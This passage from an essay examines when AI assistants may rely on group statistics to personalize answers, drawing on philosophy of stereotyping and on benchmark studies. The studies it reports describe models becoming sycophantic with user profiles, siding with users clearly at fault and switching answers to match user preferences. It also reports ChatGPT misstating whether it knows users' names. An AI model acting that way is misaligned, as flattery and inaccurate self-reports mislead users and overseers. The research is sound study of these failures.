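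Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the missing explanation on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her own life. People may generalize about one another, provided they respect this capacity. In a later version, which Beeghly quotes, Eidelson says that whoever is judging must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how the person has used her autonomy, and must not disparage her ability to make her own choices when predicting them. On Beeghly's reading, a guest at a party may expect a woman to pick up a baby on the grounds that many women would, but not on the grounds that biology leaves women no choice.

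Beeghly argues that the man on the bus meets these conditions too. He has no evidence of how the protesters have lived, and in thinking they chose badly, he accepts that they made a choice. Beeghly concludes that people may sometimes owe it to others to treat them as individuals, but that this duty depends on some deeper value, such as respect, and covers only some of the wrongful cases.

The case of the man on the bus is a good counterexample to a theory of all wrongful stereotyping. It matters less to the puzzle about sound statistics, because his beliefs about the group are false and hateful. A theory that doesn't count his stereotyping as wrong could still be right about the woman in the club.

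In the 2025 book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, Beeghly gives up looking for a single explanation of what makes stereotyping wrong. Prejudice, harm, disrespect and inequality tend to occur together when it is wrong, but none of them is present every time. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, admires the book but objects that such a list gives people who disagree about a case no way to settle it. This is a practical problem for a company writing rules for an assistant, because the company has to decide millions of cases in advance.

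Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, offer a more definite test. On their account, using statistics is compatible with treating someone as an individual when the statistics plausibly reflect that person's agency, meaning their capacity to act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions. They compare a college admissions officer who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate with a father in an emergency room who grabs the first person he sees in a white coat and asks for help with his sick son. Both rely on a correlation, but white coats are correlated with the ability to help because of what the wearers do, which is work as doctors. Muhammad's racial group has no such link to anything he might do at college.

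Munch and Knudsen prefer agency to autonomy because locking someone up, for instance, can violate her autonomy without denying her individuality. On their account, it can also be wrong to treat people only as individuals, as when two students apply to a college together and the admissions officer scores them separately. A couple who plan their savings jointly could likewise object to an assistant that advised one of them as though she decided alone.

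### Can a guess wrong someone if nobody acts on it?

Franklin faced an order as well as an assumption, but Basu holds that an assumption can wrong someone by itself. In an example that Gardiner adapts from Basu, a waiter named Spencer has noticed that Black diners tip less on average and has found research that confirms it. When Jamal, who is Black, sits down in a colleague's section, Spencer predicts a low tip and turns out to be right. Spencer isn't serving Jamal, so the prediction can't lead him to give Jamal worse service.

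Basu and Mark Schroeder call the wrong in such cases *doxastic wronging*, which means wronging a person by what one believes about them. Basu argues that people want others to relate to them as they are, not as their race or sex would lead one to expect. Someone who forms beliefs about people by observing and predicting them, as one would planets, fails to relate to them as persons. Gardiner reports that Basu applies this even to harmless deductions like Sherlock Holmes's, such as what a visitor ate for breakfast. If Basu is right, much personalization is suspect even when it is accurate.

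Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why the idea that a belief can wrong someone is puzzling. A moral objection to a belief gives no reason to think the belief is false. And if the evidence doesn't support the belief, the ordinary rules of evidence already count against it, so the moral objection seems to add nothing. DiDomenico, in *The Epistemic Insignificance of Doxastic Wronging*, separates the question of whether people can wrong others in thought from the question of whether this affects what they should believe. One could accept that Spencer wronged Jamal and still think Spencer's prediction was justified.

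Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, tentatively suggests that accuracy can make a belief more hurtful. When a burglar stays to read the owner's love letters, the true things he learns about her are part of the injury. An assistant could similarly infer from months of chats that a user is ill or that her marriage is failing, though she has told nobody. She might mind a correct guess more than a wrong one. This is a strong objection to some guesses, but it doesn't depend on doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone, because the burglar may wrong the owner by prying, not by what he comes to believe.

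### More evidence when mistakes cost more

A second group of views, known as *moral encroachment*, holds that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified, usually by requiring more or better evidence for it. Basu traces the idea to a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Rudner argued that scientists should demand more evidence that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe than that a machine stamps belt buckles properly, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* applies the same reasoning to beliefs that reflect historical discrimination. The Cosmos Club's statistics were themselves a result of racism, and Basu thinks that anyone relying on them should have looked for more evidence.

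Sarah Moss takes a stricter position. She argues that we must keep in mind that a person may differ from others in the same group, and that even believing something is *probably* true of that person can violate this requirement.

Bolinger's version depends on a distinction between being confident of a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to stop considering that it might be false and to act on it without further thought. Bolinger allows the woman in the club to be highly confident that Franklin is an attendant. But the woman may accept this only if the remaining doubt makes no difference to what she should do, or if she has a stronger kind of evidence that rules out the alternative. Here the doubt does make a difference, because she could easily wait for someone in uniform.

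Courts treat statistics with similar caution. In a standard example, 500 people watch an event for which only 25 paid. Each spectator is 95% likely to have sneaked in, yet it would be wrong to hold one of them liable on that evidence alone. In another case, testimony from an eyewitness who is right only 80% of the time could be enough to hold someone liable. Bolinger suggests that testimony can rule out an alternative that a statistic leaves open, even when the statistic makes the claim more probable.

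Bolinger argues that mistakes like the misplaced coat check matter, even if each one may seem small, because they pile up on the same people. Suppose 100 people each meet 100 strangers, who all guess at their status and are wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the 500 wrong guesses are spread out at about five per person. But if every stranger relies on the same visible trait, and that trait is misleading for five of the people, every stranger misjudges those five and nobody misjudges the other 95. The error rate is still 5%. Someone who is always misjudged loses opportunities to show authority and may change how she lives to avoid the next mistake.

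Bolinger's view also implies that a guess needs less support if the guesser will discover a mistake before it does harm, or if the person chose to send the signal. A guest who takes Franklin for an attendant may walk over to him, because she knows that his missing nameplate will reveal her mistake before she speaks. If Franklin came to a fancy-dress party in a staff uniform, he could hardly complain when someone took him for staff, because he chose to wear it.

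### Evidence alone, or no judgment at all

Gardiner rejects moral encroachment because it can make beliefs incoherent. Most people have brown eyes, so one may believe that a random person probably has them. Because of racism, brown-eyed people make up an even larger share of prisoners. There is therefore better evidence that a random prisoner has brown eyes, but the moral stakes are higher, so moral encroachment could rule out this belief while allowing the less-supported one about a random person. Requiring more evidence only for unflattering beliefs creates a similar problem. It is irrational, though it may be kind, for a teacher to believe that half the class will do better than average and form no belief about the other half.

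Gardiner thinks the ordinary rules of evidence explain most of what is wrong in these cases. People exaggerate the differences between groups, and they notice race and sex while missing better clues. They also treat a probability as a fact. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, the evidence shows only that the dead bird was probably yellow. A belief based on statistics should also be easy to give up. While Gardiner was writing the paper in a coffee shop, two young men asked how the homework was going. It was reasonable to assume Gardiner was a student, but they kept believing it after Gardiner explained that the work was a book chapter, and one of them offered writing advice.

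Basu is not persuaded that evidence explains everything. Even if the man in the club had been an attendant, the woman should have considered that he might be a member. Basu thinks the best explanation for this is that it would have been racist not to.

The disagreement matters less for an assistant that keeps track of probabilities, because it can hold whatever probability the evidence supports and let the stakes affect its recommendation, as in the earlier calculations of expected harm. This satisfies Gardiner, since the stakes don't change the probability, and it comes close to what Bolinger asks, since the assistant never treats a likely guess as settled. Moss would still object to some of the probabilities. An assistant that saves a guess to memory as a plain fact also comes very close to accepting it in Bolinger's sense.

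Ross, in *Profiling, Neutrality and Social Equality*, agrees with Gardiner that only evidence bears on whether a belief is justified, but thinks that people can have moral reasons not to form the belief at all. Suppose a café's security footage shows that members of one ethnic group commit 90% of teaspoon thefts. Some spoons go missing after two groups of customers leave, one of which was from that ethnic group. Ross thinks the waiter should suspend judgment even about which table is more likely to have taken them. The waiter can do this without believing against the evidence, just as a car buyer may reasonably put off deciding until she has read a knowledgeable friend's email, however strongly the evidence already favours one car.

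Ross's main reason is social equality. People should hold one another in equal esteem until they have distinguished themselves for good or ill. This counts against flattering guesses as well as insulting ones, and against guesses that nobody acts on, such as a reader's guesses about strangers in a magazine. But Ross's rule covers only virtue, vice and intelligence, so doctors may use ancestry when screening for sickle cell disease. It is also reasonable to be wary of a new neighbour who was one of twenty crew members on a ship where nineteen of them tortured a passenger. Working on that ship was a single episode in the neighbour's life, so this wariness doesn't add to the oppression of any lasting group.

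Ross also warns that beliefs about a group distort how people interpret later evidence. An observer who already thinks that members of some group drive badly will take one careless turn as confirmation, but will see the same turn by someone else as a lapse. Only part of this violates Bayes' rule. The turn should multiply the odds of bad driving by the same factor for both drivers, so an observer who treats it as stronger evidence against one of them is counting group membership twice. But the final estimates will still differ, because the starting estimates did. If Ross also objects to that difference, the objection is to using group priors at all, and it applies even to an ideal reasoner.

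### When the assistant knows only that she is 68

Suppose the assistant knows only the investor's age. It might recommend a cautious mix as before, giving its reason and asking a question. It might also make a favourable guess without telling her. Older people have a reputation for being careful with money, so it might assume she is prudent and leave out a warning about putting everything into one company. The philosophers discussed above did not write about this case, but their views seem to have the following implications.

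| View | Cautious mix, with the reason and a question | Silent guess that she is prudent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use all available information (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Acceptable, because it seeks what is missing | A failure, because one question would reveal more |
| Respect autonomy (Eidelson) | Acceptable, because it leaves the choice to her | Doubtful, if evidence of her past choices is within reach |
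| Attend to agency (Munch and Knudsen) | Acceptable as a guess about her needs, unclear as a guess about her wishes | A failure, unless something she has done explains it |
| Beliefs can wrong (Basu) | Uncomfortable, if it treats her as something to predict | Possibly a wrong to her, even if true |
| Moral encroachment (Bolinger) | Acceptable, because it takes nothing for granted | Not justified, because a mistake could cost her savings |
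| Evidence alone (Gardiner) | Acceptable, if tentative | Acceptable only if the evidence supports it, which a reputation hardly does |
| Suspend judgment (Ross) | Acceptable, because it concerns her needs | Wrong to form, because prudence is a virtue |

In the earlier calculation, asking the user directly was worthwhile when 20% of users her age wanted mostly shares. If the assistant were certain that she wanted caution, it should recommend the mix without asking. The doubt therefore changes the best action, so under Bolinger's test the assistant may not take her caution for granted. If only 2% wanted mostly shares, asking wasn't worthwhile, and the test would allow the assumption, at least if one counts only the harm of a single mistake. But those 2% might meet the same assumption everywhere they go for advice, which Bolinger would count as a further harm.

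The agency account gives a less definite answer. Her age affects how soon she is likely to need the money, whatever sort of person she is. It is weaker evidence of what she wants. Munch and Knudsen would presumably object to explaining her wishes by her age alone. Yet many people do decide to take fewer risks as they approach retirement, so their own choices help explain why age and caution go together, just as a doctor's choices help explain her white coat. The account needs a criterion for how direct the link to a person's choices must be.

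All of these views support looking for evidence about the investor herself and letting it override guesses based on her age. They all count against pressing the cautious mix on her after she has described her pension and her wishes. They disagree mainly about whether an accurate, well-supported guess can be wrong if it stays unspoken. Gardiner sees nothing wrong with such a guess, while Basu thinks it can wrong the investor. Ross would forbid it if it concerned her virtues, vices or intelligence, and Bolinger would forbid taking a guess for granted on weak evidence, even if it happened to be true.

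The disagreement matters less in practice for an assistant than for a waiter. Spencer can keep a prediction to himself, but an assistant's guess may affect the length, tone or content of an answer without the user noticing. If a guess never affects any answer, the user has little to complain about, except perhaps on grounds of privacy.

### How an assistant differs from a stranger

The woman's assumption could only benefit her, by saving her some trouble, while Franklin bore the risk of a mistake. An assistant, like a doctor, guesses for the benefit of the person it is guessing about, which makes group statistics easier to justify. But if it gives every 68-year-old the cautious mix, the 80% who want caution benefit from a quick answer, while the 20% who want shares get a mix they don't want and aren't compensated by the benefit to the others.

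Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson both require people to consider evidence only if it is reasonably available. This excuses people who have to judge strangers at a distance, such as the man on the bus, who can't interview the protesters. An assistant is already talking to the user, so it can also ask. These modest-sounding conditions therefore demand a lot of an assistant, though a question still has to be worth the user's time.

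The third difference is scale. Bolinger has to explain why the woman in the club should answer for a pattern that thousands of other people create, and she borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause agony. A widely used assistant is more like one torturer who presses all the buttons. If a million 68-year-olds ask how to invest and the assistant considers only their age, the same rule gives 200,000 of them advice that doesn't suit them. Its developer can't excuse the errors by saying that each one is small or that others are responsible for the rest.

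Hinsch argues in *Differences That Make a Difference* that profiling is a universal feature of human thought and not wrong in itself, and that computers mainly change its scale and predictive power. Hinsch also sees a benefit in profiling by computer, because people program such systems explicitly and can monitor them more easily than human intuition. This is less true of language models. Nobody programmed Gemma to treat users who mention miso soup as Asian, and researchers needed probes to discover that it does.

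Once someone has found such a guess, though, it may be possible to correct the model for every user at once. The Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who suggests that if people can measure a model's stereotypes accurately, they can try to insist that it "believe" something different. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should say when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. This would work like the missing nameplate in Bolinger's example, because the user could correct the mistake before it did harm.

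Basu's view is harder to apply to an assistant, because it is unclear whether an assistant believes anything. The same problem arises for COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that the program's predictions may wrong defendants even if nobody acts on them, in a way that is the same as doxastic wronging or analogous to it. But Basu's account of the wrong depends on the role beliefs play in relationships between people. Someone who doubts that an assistant can have such a relationship with its users has reason to doubt that its unspoken guesses wrong them. The objections from harm, unequal service and privacy would still apply, because they don't require the assistant to have a mind.

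*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that generative AI should not ignore group membership altogether, because careless use of identity leads to stereotyping but ignoring identity can hide real disadvantages, so no default is neutral. The earlier example supports this conclusion even though it involves no injustice. In it, 40% of all adults want mostly shares, compared with 20% of those aged 68. An assistant that disregarded the investor's age would still have to start from some figure, and if it used the one for all adults, it would be judging her by a larger and less relevant group. To avoid judging her by any group, it would have to ask her what she wants or make its advice conditional on her answer.

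## Which parts of an answer should depend on the user?

An assistant can personalize only part of an answer, keeping the facts the same for everyone while adapting the explanation and the recommendation to the user. Researchers have started to measure how each part changes once a model knows something about the user. They have found that models change some parts that should stay the same and fail to adapt others that should change.

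### Facts and judgments of quality

A model's confidence in a claim about the world shouldn't depend on who asks, but it can depend on what the user says. If the investor says her bank has just cut its savings rate, the model has a reason to believe it, but her hope that shares will do well gives it no reason to expect that they will.

It is harder to say whether judgments of quality should depend on the user, because "good" usually means good for some purpose. Suppose a user shows the assistant a plan for a café that will lose a little money every year. The plan may be fine for someone with a secure pension who wants company, and terrible for someone who needs the café to provide a living. The verdict can therefore depend on the user's finances and goals, but it shouldn't depend on how proud they are of the plan. Two people with the same plan, finances and goals should get the same verdict,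 even if the assistant words it more gently for one of them.

On plain factual questions, the better models come close to this standard. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness* (2025) reports that, with personalization, GPT-4.1 (2025) and Llama 3 70B (2024) failed on 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. Smaller models could fail on more than 20%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model can answer a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

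Questions that invite a point of view cause more problems. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a benchmark called PRISK. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with stored memories, or with both. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health, mood and preferences. The memories were invented conversations on a topic close to the question, but they contained nothing that would help answer it.

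The table gives results for six of the models, which date from 2024 to 2026. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. *Relevance* is high when the answer makes no needless references to the user. *Useful options* is the share of all the suggestions useful to this user that the answer included. *Resistance* is high when the answer doesn't shift towards the user's views.

| Model | Relevance, profile | Useful options, no profile | Useful options, profile | Resistance, no profile | Resistance, profile |
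| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 76.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.3 | 86.5 | 46.9 | 99.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 71.3 | 37.0 | 55.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.5 | 80.0 | 40.6 | 99.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 77.8 | 50.4 | 100 | 46.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 50.9 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 30.9 |

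Resistance to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree too much with users, fell furthest. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* distinguishes agreement sycophancy, in which a model won't tell users that they are wrong, from perspective sycophancy, in which it mirrors their values and political views. PRISK covers both. To test the first, Wang, Wu and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When users were clearly at fault, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with them 67.5% of the time without a profile, and more often with one.

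For the second, they reversed the preference in a user's profile and asked the same question again. In 94.8% of cases, the answer switched sides. The researchers had selected questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user, so people with opposite preferences were getting opposite accounts of the same matter. Switching would have been good service if the user were choosing between two holidays.

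Another model did the scoring, and six people who checked a sample of 102 records agreed with it about 85% to 90% of the time, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable. Differences between models are harder to interpret because their resistance scores ranged from 49 to 100 even without a profile.

A model can be warmer without being more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Personalization brought the models emotionally closer to the user, but its effect on their independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing. An assistant could therefore adapt its sympathy to the café owner without changing its verdict.

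### Details with no bearing on the question

When given a profile, many models also brought up the user for no reason. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe answers that framed a plain fact around someone's age or mood, or turned a factual reply into personal advice. This is often just irritating, but accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning also fell by up to 4.3%.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes using 1,700 test questions written for 20 users with long conversation histories. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking and kitchen tools asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The researchers compared six models with and without memory, using four memory systems. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini, from 2024, scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38.0 and 77.6 with it. Overall scores, which also cover sycophancy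 and repetition, fell by 26% to 61%.

Part of the problem is how memory systems search. They typically convert the question and each stored note into lists of numbers, then fetch the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some note is always the closest, so unless the system can return nothing, it will give the model a note even when none is relevant. Hu and colleagues found that the systems fetched many notes with little similarity to the question.

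The model then gives those notes too much weight. Language models compute *attention* scores, which govern how much they draw on each part of the input. After adjusting for length, the models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention scores don't prove that the memories influenced the answers, but the fall in the benchmark scores also suggests that they did. Memory also made models less likely to correct users. On questions that contained a false statement related to the user's profile, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 81 to about 40.

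Better matching wouldn't solve the problem, because a note can be on the right topic and still not matter, as with the marathon runner who asks what socks to buy. Hu and colleagues wrote 100 questions like this, which sound related to the user's interests but aren't about them. For these questions, one memory system fetched notes that were about 80% similar, and the models made mistakes about as often as they did on the unrelated questions.

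Deciding first whether a question calls for any memory may help. In PRISK, which included this step, memories alone hardly reduced relevance, and no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google scored below 98.6. The two benchmarks mostly used different models and questions, so this is only a rough comparison.

Filtering the notes after the search can make an assistant worse at recalling things it should know. In tests with GPT-4o mini, the filters that most improved the OP-Bench score, by up to 20%, often reduced this recall, by up to 8.5%. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the general problem an "over-personalization tax", meaning that models that get better at using what they know about a user may also overuse it. They found that adding a memory module made the problem worse in some models and better in others.

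Wang, Wu and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, telling the model to consider, before it answered, whether it needed the profile and memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's relevance score rose from 21.5 to 81.0, but its score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0. So a model can stop mentioning what it knows about a user and still favour answers that user wants to hear.

### Warnings and high-stakes advice

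An assistant that ignores its user unless she asks it not to, as these results might suggest it should, could give dangerous advice on health and money. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, give the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less and exercise more suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

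To measure this danger, the researchers gave three 2025 models questions that anyone might ask and no information about the user. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, where high meant several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. Another OpenAI model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for each client.

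| Answers from | Subject | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | Finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

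On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The answers that seemed safe in general scored about two points lower when the judge considered a highly vulnerable client.

The size of the drop is uncertain because nobody checked the ratings against human experts' ratings. A judge that reads about an ill, isolated client in debt might mark down almost any advice. One could test for this by having the judge rate advice that a good professional wrote for that client. But the finding is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in tests that rate answers without reference to a particular user.

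Explaining their situation in a few facts seems to protect users only partly. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. With five, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the generic rating. The choice of facts made little difference. The five that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention were nearly the same as the five that professionals considered most important, with an average overlap of 4.5 out of 5 for health and 3.75 for finance. People seem to know which facts matter, at least when a researcher asks them, but a few facts don't tell the model everything relevant about their situation.

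An assistant can protect some vulnerable users without guessing who they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in fifty people who ask about getting in shape has a history of eating disorders, and that standard advice does each of them 10 units of harm. If a one-sentence warning halves that harm, it prevents an average of 0.1 units per answer. The assistant should therefore give everyone the warning as long as the inconvenience of reading it averages less than 0.1 units.

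A completely different answer, with no calorie targets, might prevent all of the harm but be less useful to everyone else, a loss of 0.5 each. By the same arithmetic, the assistant should give that answer once the chance of an eating disorder exceeds about 5%. Fairly weak evidence can therefore justify a more careful answer, even if it is far too weak to justify a different investment. But at a chance of 5%, nineteen out of twenty people who get the careful answer don't need it, and anyone who repeatedly triggers it without needing it will keep getting worse answers.

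Memory is also most valuable here. A user who mentioned her treatment in March may not repeat it in November, when she asks about getting in shape. A system that used old conversations only on request would never bother her with irrelevant details, but it would also miss the treatment. The assistant needs to consider whether a stored fact would change the best answer, rather than whether it is on the same topic.

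### Recommendations

Recommendations should depend on the user more than any other part of an answer. But attempts to personalize often produce answers that fit the user's preferences less well than generic ones. *PrefDisco* tested 22 models on ten tasks with simulated users, and this happened in 42.6% of the combinations of model and task. The models tended not to ask questions when they could, though asking helped.

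The PRISK scores for useful options seem to show something similar. With a profile, the average model included 43.5% of the suggestions that would have been useful to the user, down from 81.3% without one. But a shorter list isn't always worse. If twelve suggestions would be useful to someone, a generic answer with ten of them scores 83% and one with only the best five scores 42%, yet many people would prefer the five. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since a separate analysis of 800 records in the same paper seems to put the effect of a profile at only 5.5 points. It is more worrying that the omissions varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. If the assistant leaves out an option because of a user's age, she can't choose it and won't know why it's missing.

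In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared what people want from chatbots with what they get. In spring 2025, they showed 1,200 Americans, half of them Black and half White, a selection from 60 everyday requests and asked whether a chatbot should personalize its answer using what it already knew or had inferred about them. Support for personalizing was highest for "What should I make for dinner tonight?", at 66%, and lowest for two requests for help with computer code, at 21%.

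| Type of request | Share of answers that people wanted personalized |
| --- | --- |
| Travel | 56.5% |
| Employment | 52.6% |
| Health | 41.1% |
| Law | 31.1% |
| Technology | 29.7% |
| Subjective questions | 47.7% |
| Objective questions | 33.8% |

People thus tend to want personalization more for recommendations than for facts. But the survey asked about each answer as a whole, so people who wanted personalized answers to objective questions may have wanted only the explanation personalized. There was also no consensus, even about dinner, where a third of people wanted the same suggestions as everyone else.

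The researchers then recruited 800 more people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Half used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, and half used Gemini. Each person turned personalization on, pasted 13 standard questions into their own account and sent back the answers. This was much closer to real use than the experiments with invented users, and the answers were much less personalized by group. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, but most other differences by race or gender were too small to distinguish from chance.

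Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods also differed by gender. There was preliminary evidence that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. American law forbids advertisers to target housing or credit by gender, but it isn't clear how that law applies to a chatbot's advice.

When Wang, Beeghly and colleagues instead put the user's race or gender into the prompt, as Kantharuban and colleagues had done, the differences became very large. GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Little Women* to every woman and no men, and *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White users. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one of 400 people. The field study's sample could have been too small to detect small differences, and ChatGPT now draws on more of a user's history than it did then. Still, the contrast supports the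 earlier suspicion that stating a user's group exaggerates the effect.

Answers that aren't personalized have drawbacks too. Nearly everyone who asked ChatGPT for cuisines to try got Italian and Mexican, and only four people got Ethiopian. Black participants wanted answers to take account of race for 16.7% of requests, compared with 11.1% for White participants. Women wanted answers to take account of gender for 23.0% of requests, compared with 19.9% for men. But the groups that wanted this more often also worried more about both stereotyped and generic answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black participants rated their worry at 6.4 for stereotyped answers and 6.2 for generic ones, compared with 3.6 and 4.8 for White participants. Women also worried more than men about both.

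A Black user who turns personalization off gets answers designed around someone else, but if she turns it on, she risks getting answers based on a stereotype. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues call this a *double bind*.

Evidence about the individual partly resolves this dilemma. A user who says that she cooks Ethiopian food can get good restaurant suggestions without the assistant guessing her race. But she still has to explain more than a user whom the default already suits, so the researchers also suggest making the default less Western. A list of five cuisines can include less popular ones, and a more varied list would serve many people whom the assistant knows nothing about.

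### Tone

Akbulut and colleagues' experiment with relationship advice is the best test so far of how personalization feels to users. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days in a row, about topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third's had a persona based on a long questionnaire.

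Participants rated both personalized chatbots as much more personal, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate, and they didn't feel closer to them. All three groups found their chatbot more useful and felt closer to it as the days passed. The stored profiles may have added so little because participants described their situations during the conversations anyway. The experiment didn't measure whether the personalized advice was better.

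After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot to seem to know them so soon. But on the first day, the memory chatbot had nothing to remember, so it differed from the control only in being instructed to personalize. If the result is real, a familiar manner may put people off even when the chatbot has no information about them. The researchers hadn't registered this comparison in advance, and they made many others, so it needs repeating. The gap narrowed over the five days, especially in the questionnaire group.

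Memory also affected what people did. Over the five days, those whose chatbot remembered them increased how much they revealed about themselves faster than the others did, although they didn't report being more open. In a separate task at the end, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. These effects were small, and again the researchers hadn't registered them in advance. But they suggest that asking users whether they like an assistant's tone won't reveal all of its effects on them.

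### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. A model that follows this guidance will have to draw conclusions about its users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the wider revision because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

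Some of the document's five values limit those conclusions. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, which should rule out changing facts to please a user or presenting a guess about her as knowledge. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which supports more careful answers for vulnerable users. These values conflict in hard cases, such as the widow whose husband always handled their savings. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

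Anthropic also relies on judgment. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that Anthropic uses in training and that explains why it wants the behaviour it does. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document.

Microsoft's rule that Copilot should never personalize on traits such as age, race or health is stricter and easier to check. It prevents many stereotypes, but it treats all parts of an answer alike. Taken literally, it would stop Copilot from using a history of anorexia either to choose a film or to make diet advice safer. Anthropic's practice of keeping health out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in has a similar drawback, though the user can avoid it by opting in.

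In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, published in December 2025, OpenAI said it was starting to roll out a model that predicts users' ages. This is implicit personalization as a matter of policy. It is easier to defend than guessing a user's age to choose an investment, because treating a child as an adult may do far more harm than treating an adult as a child. But the model will misjudge some adults, perhaps those who write simply or ask about schoolwork, and they need an easy way to correct its guess.

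### Should an assistant say when identity shaped its answer?

Kantharuban and colleagues propose that chatbots disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. Users could then correct mistakes, and the investor could object to the use of her age even if the suggestion was sound.

The main difficulty is that models don't reliably report what influenced their answers. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues tested something much simpler by having people ask ChatGPT whether it knew their name. ChatGPT told 39% of users who had entered a name in its settings that it didn't know their name. It gave a name to 24% of those who hadn't entered one, and the name was wrong in 15 of 36 cases. A model that can't report whether it has a name on file is unlikely to report accurately how the name affected its advice. A false assurance could be worse than saying nothing, because it would discourage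 the user from checking.

The company could instead disclose the influence of stored notes, since its software can record which ones entered the conversation. It could also generate the answer again without them and show what changed. A second answer costs money, and some of the differences would be due to chance, so this makes most sense for important recommendations.

Disclosure also does little good if users don't see it. ChatGPT already had a page listing its saved memories at the time of the field study, but 68% of the users the researchers asked didn't know about it, including 55% of those who had memories saved there. After looking at their saved memories, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. A company can't simply ask users for their rules in advance either. When people in the survey wrote instructions about what to personalize, 22% wanted work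 left out, 9% wanted only work included, and many others wrote something too vague to follow. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the same paper, reports that only 1% mentioned demographics.

An assistant can also disclose too much. Jiang and colleagues call it over-personalization when an assistant announces that it knows what the user likes or reveals a sensitive inference about her. A user who has told nobody that she is ill may not want to read that her assistant took her illness into account. If the assistant isn't willing to tell her about such an inference, it has a good reason not to use it, unless her safety is at stake.

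Conditional advice often avoids this problem, because it states the assumption without mentioning the user's identity. But it doesn't cover what the assistant has left out, which is what users most need to be told about. A short note, such as "I've left out single-company shares because you mentioned living on your savings", would let the user ask for them to be included.

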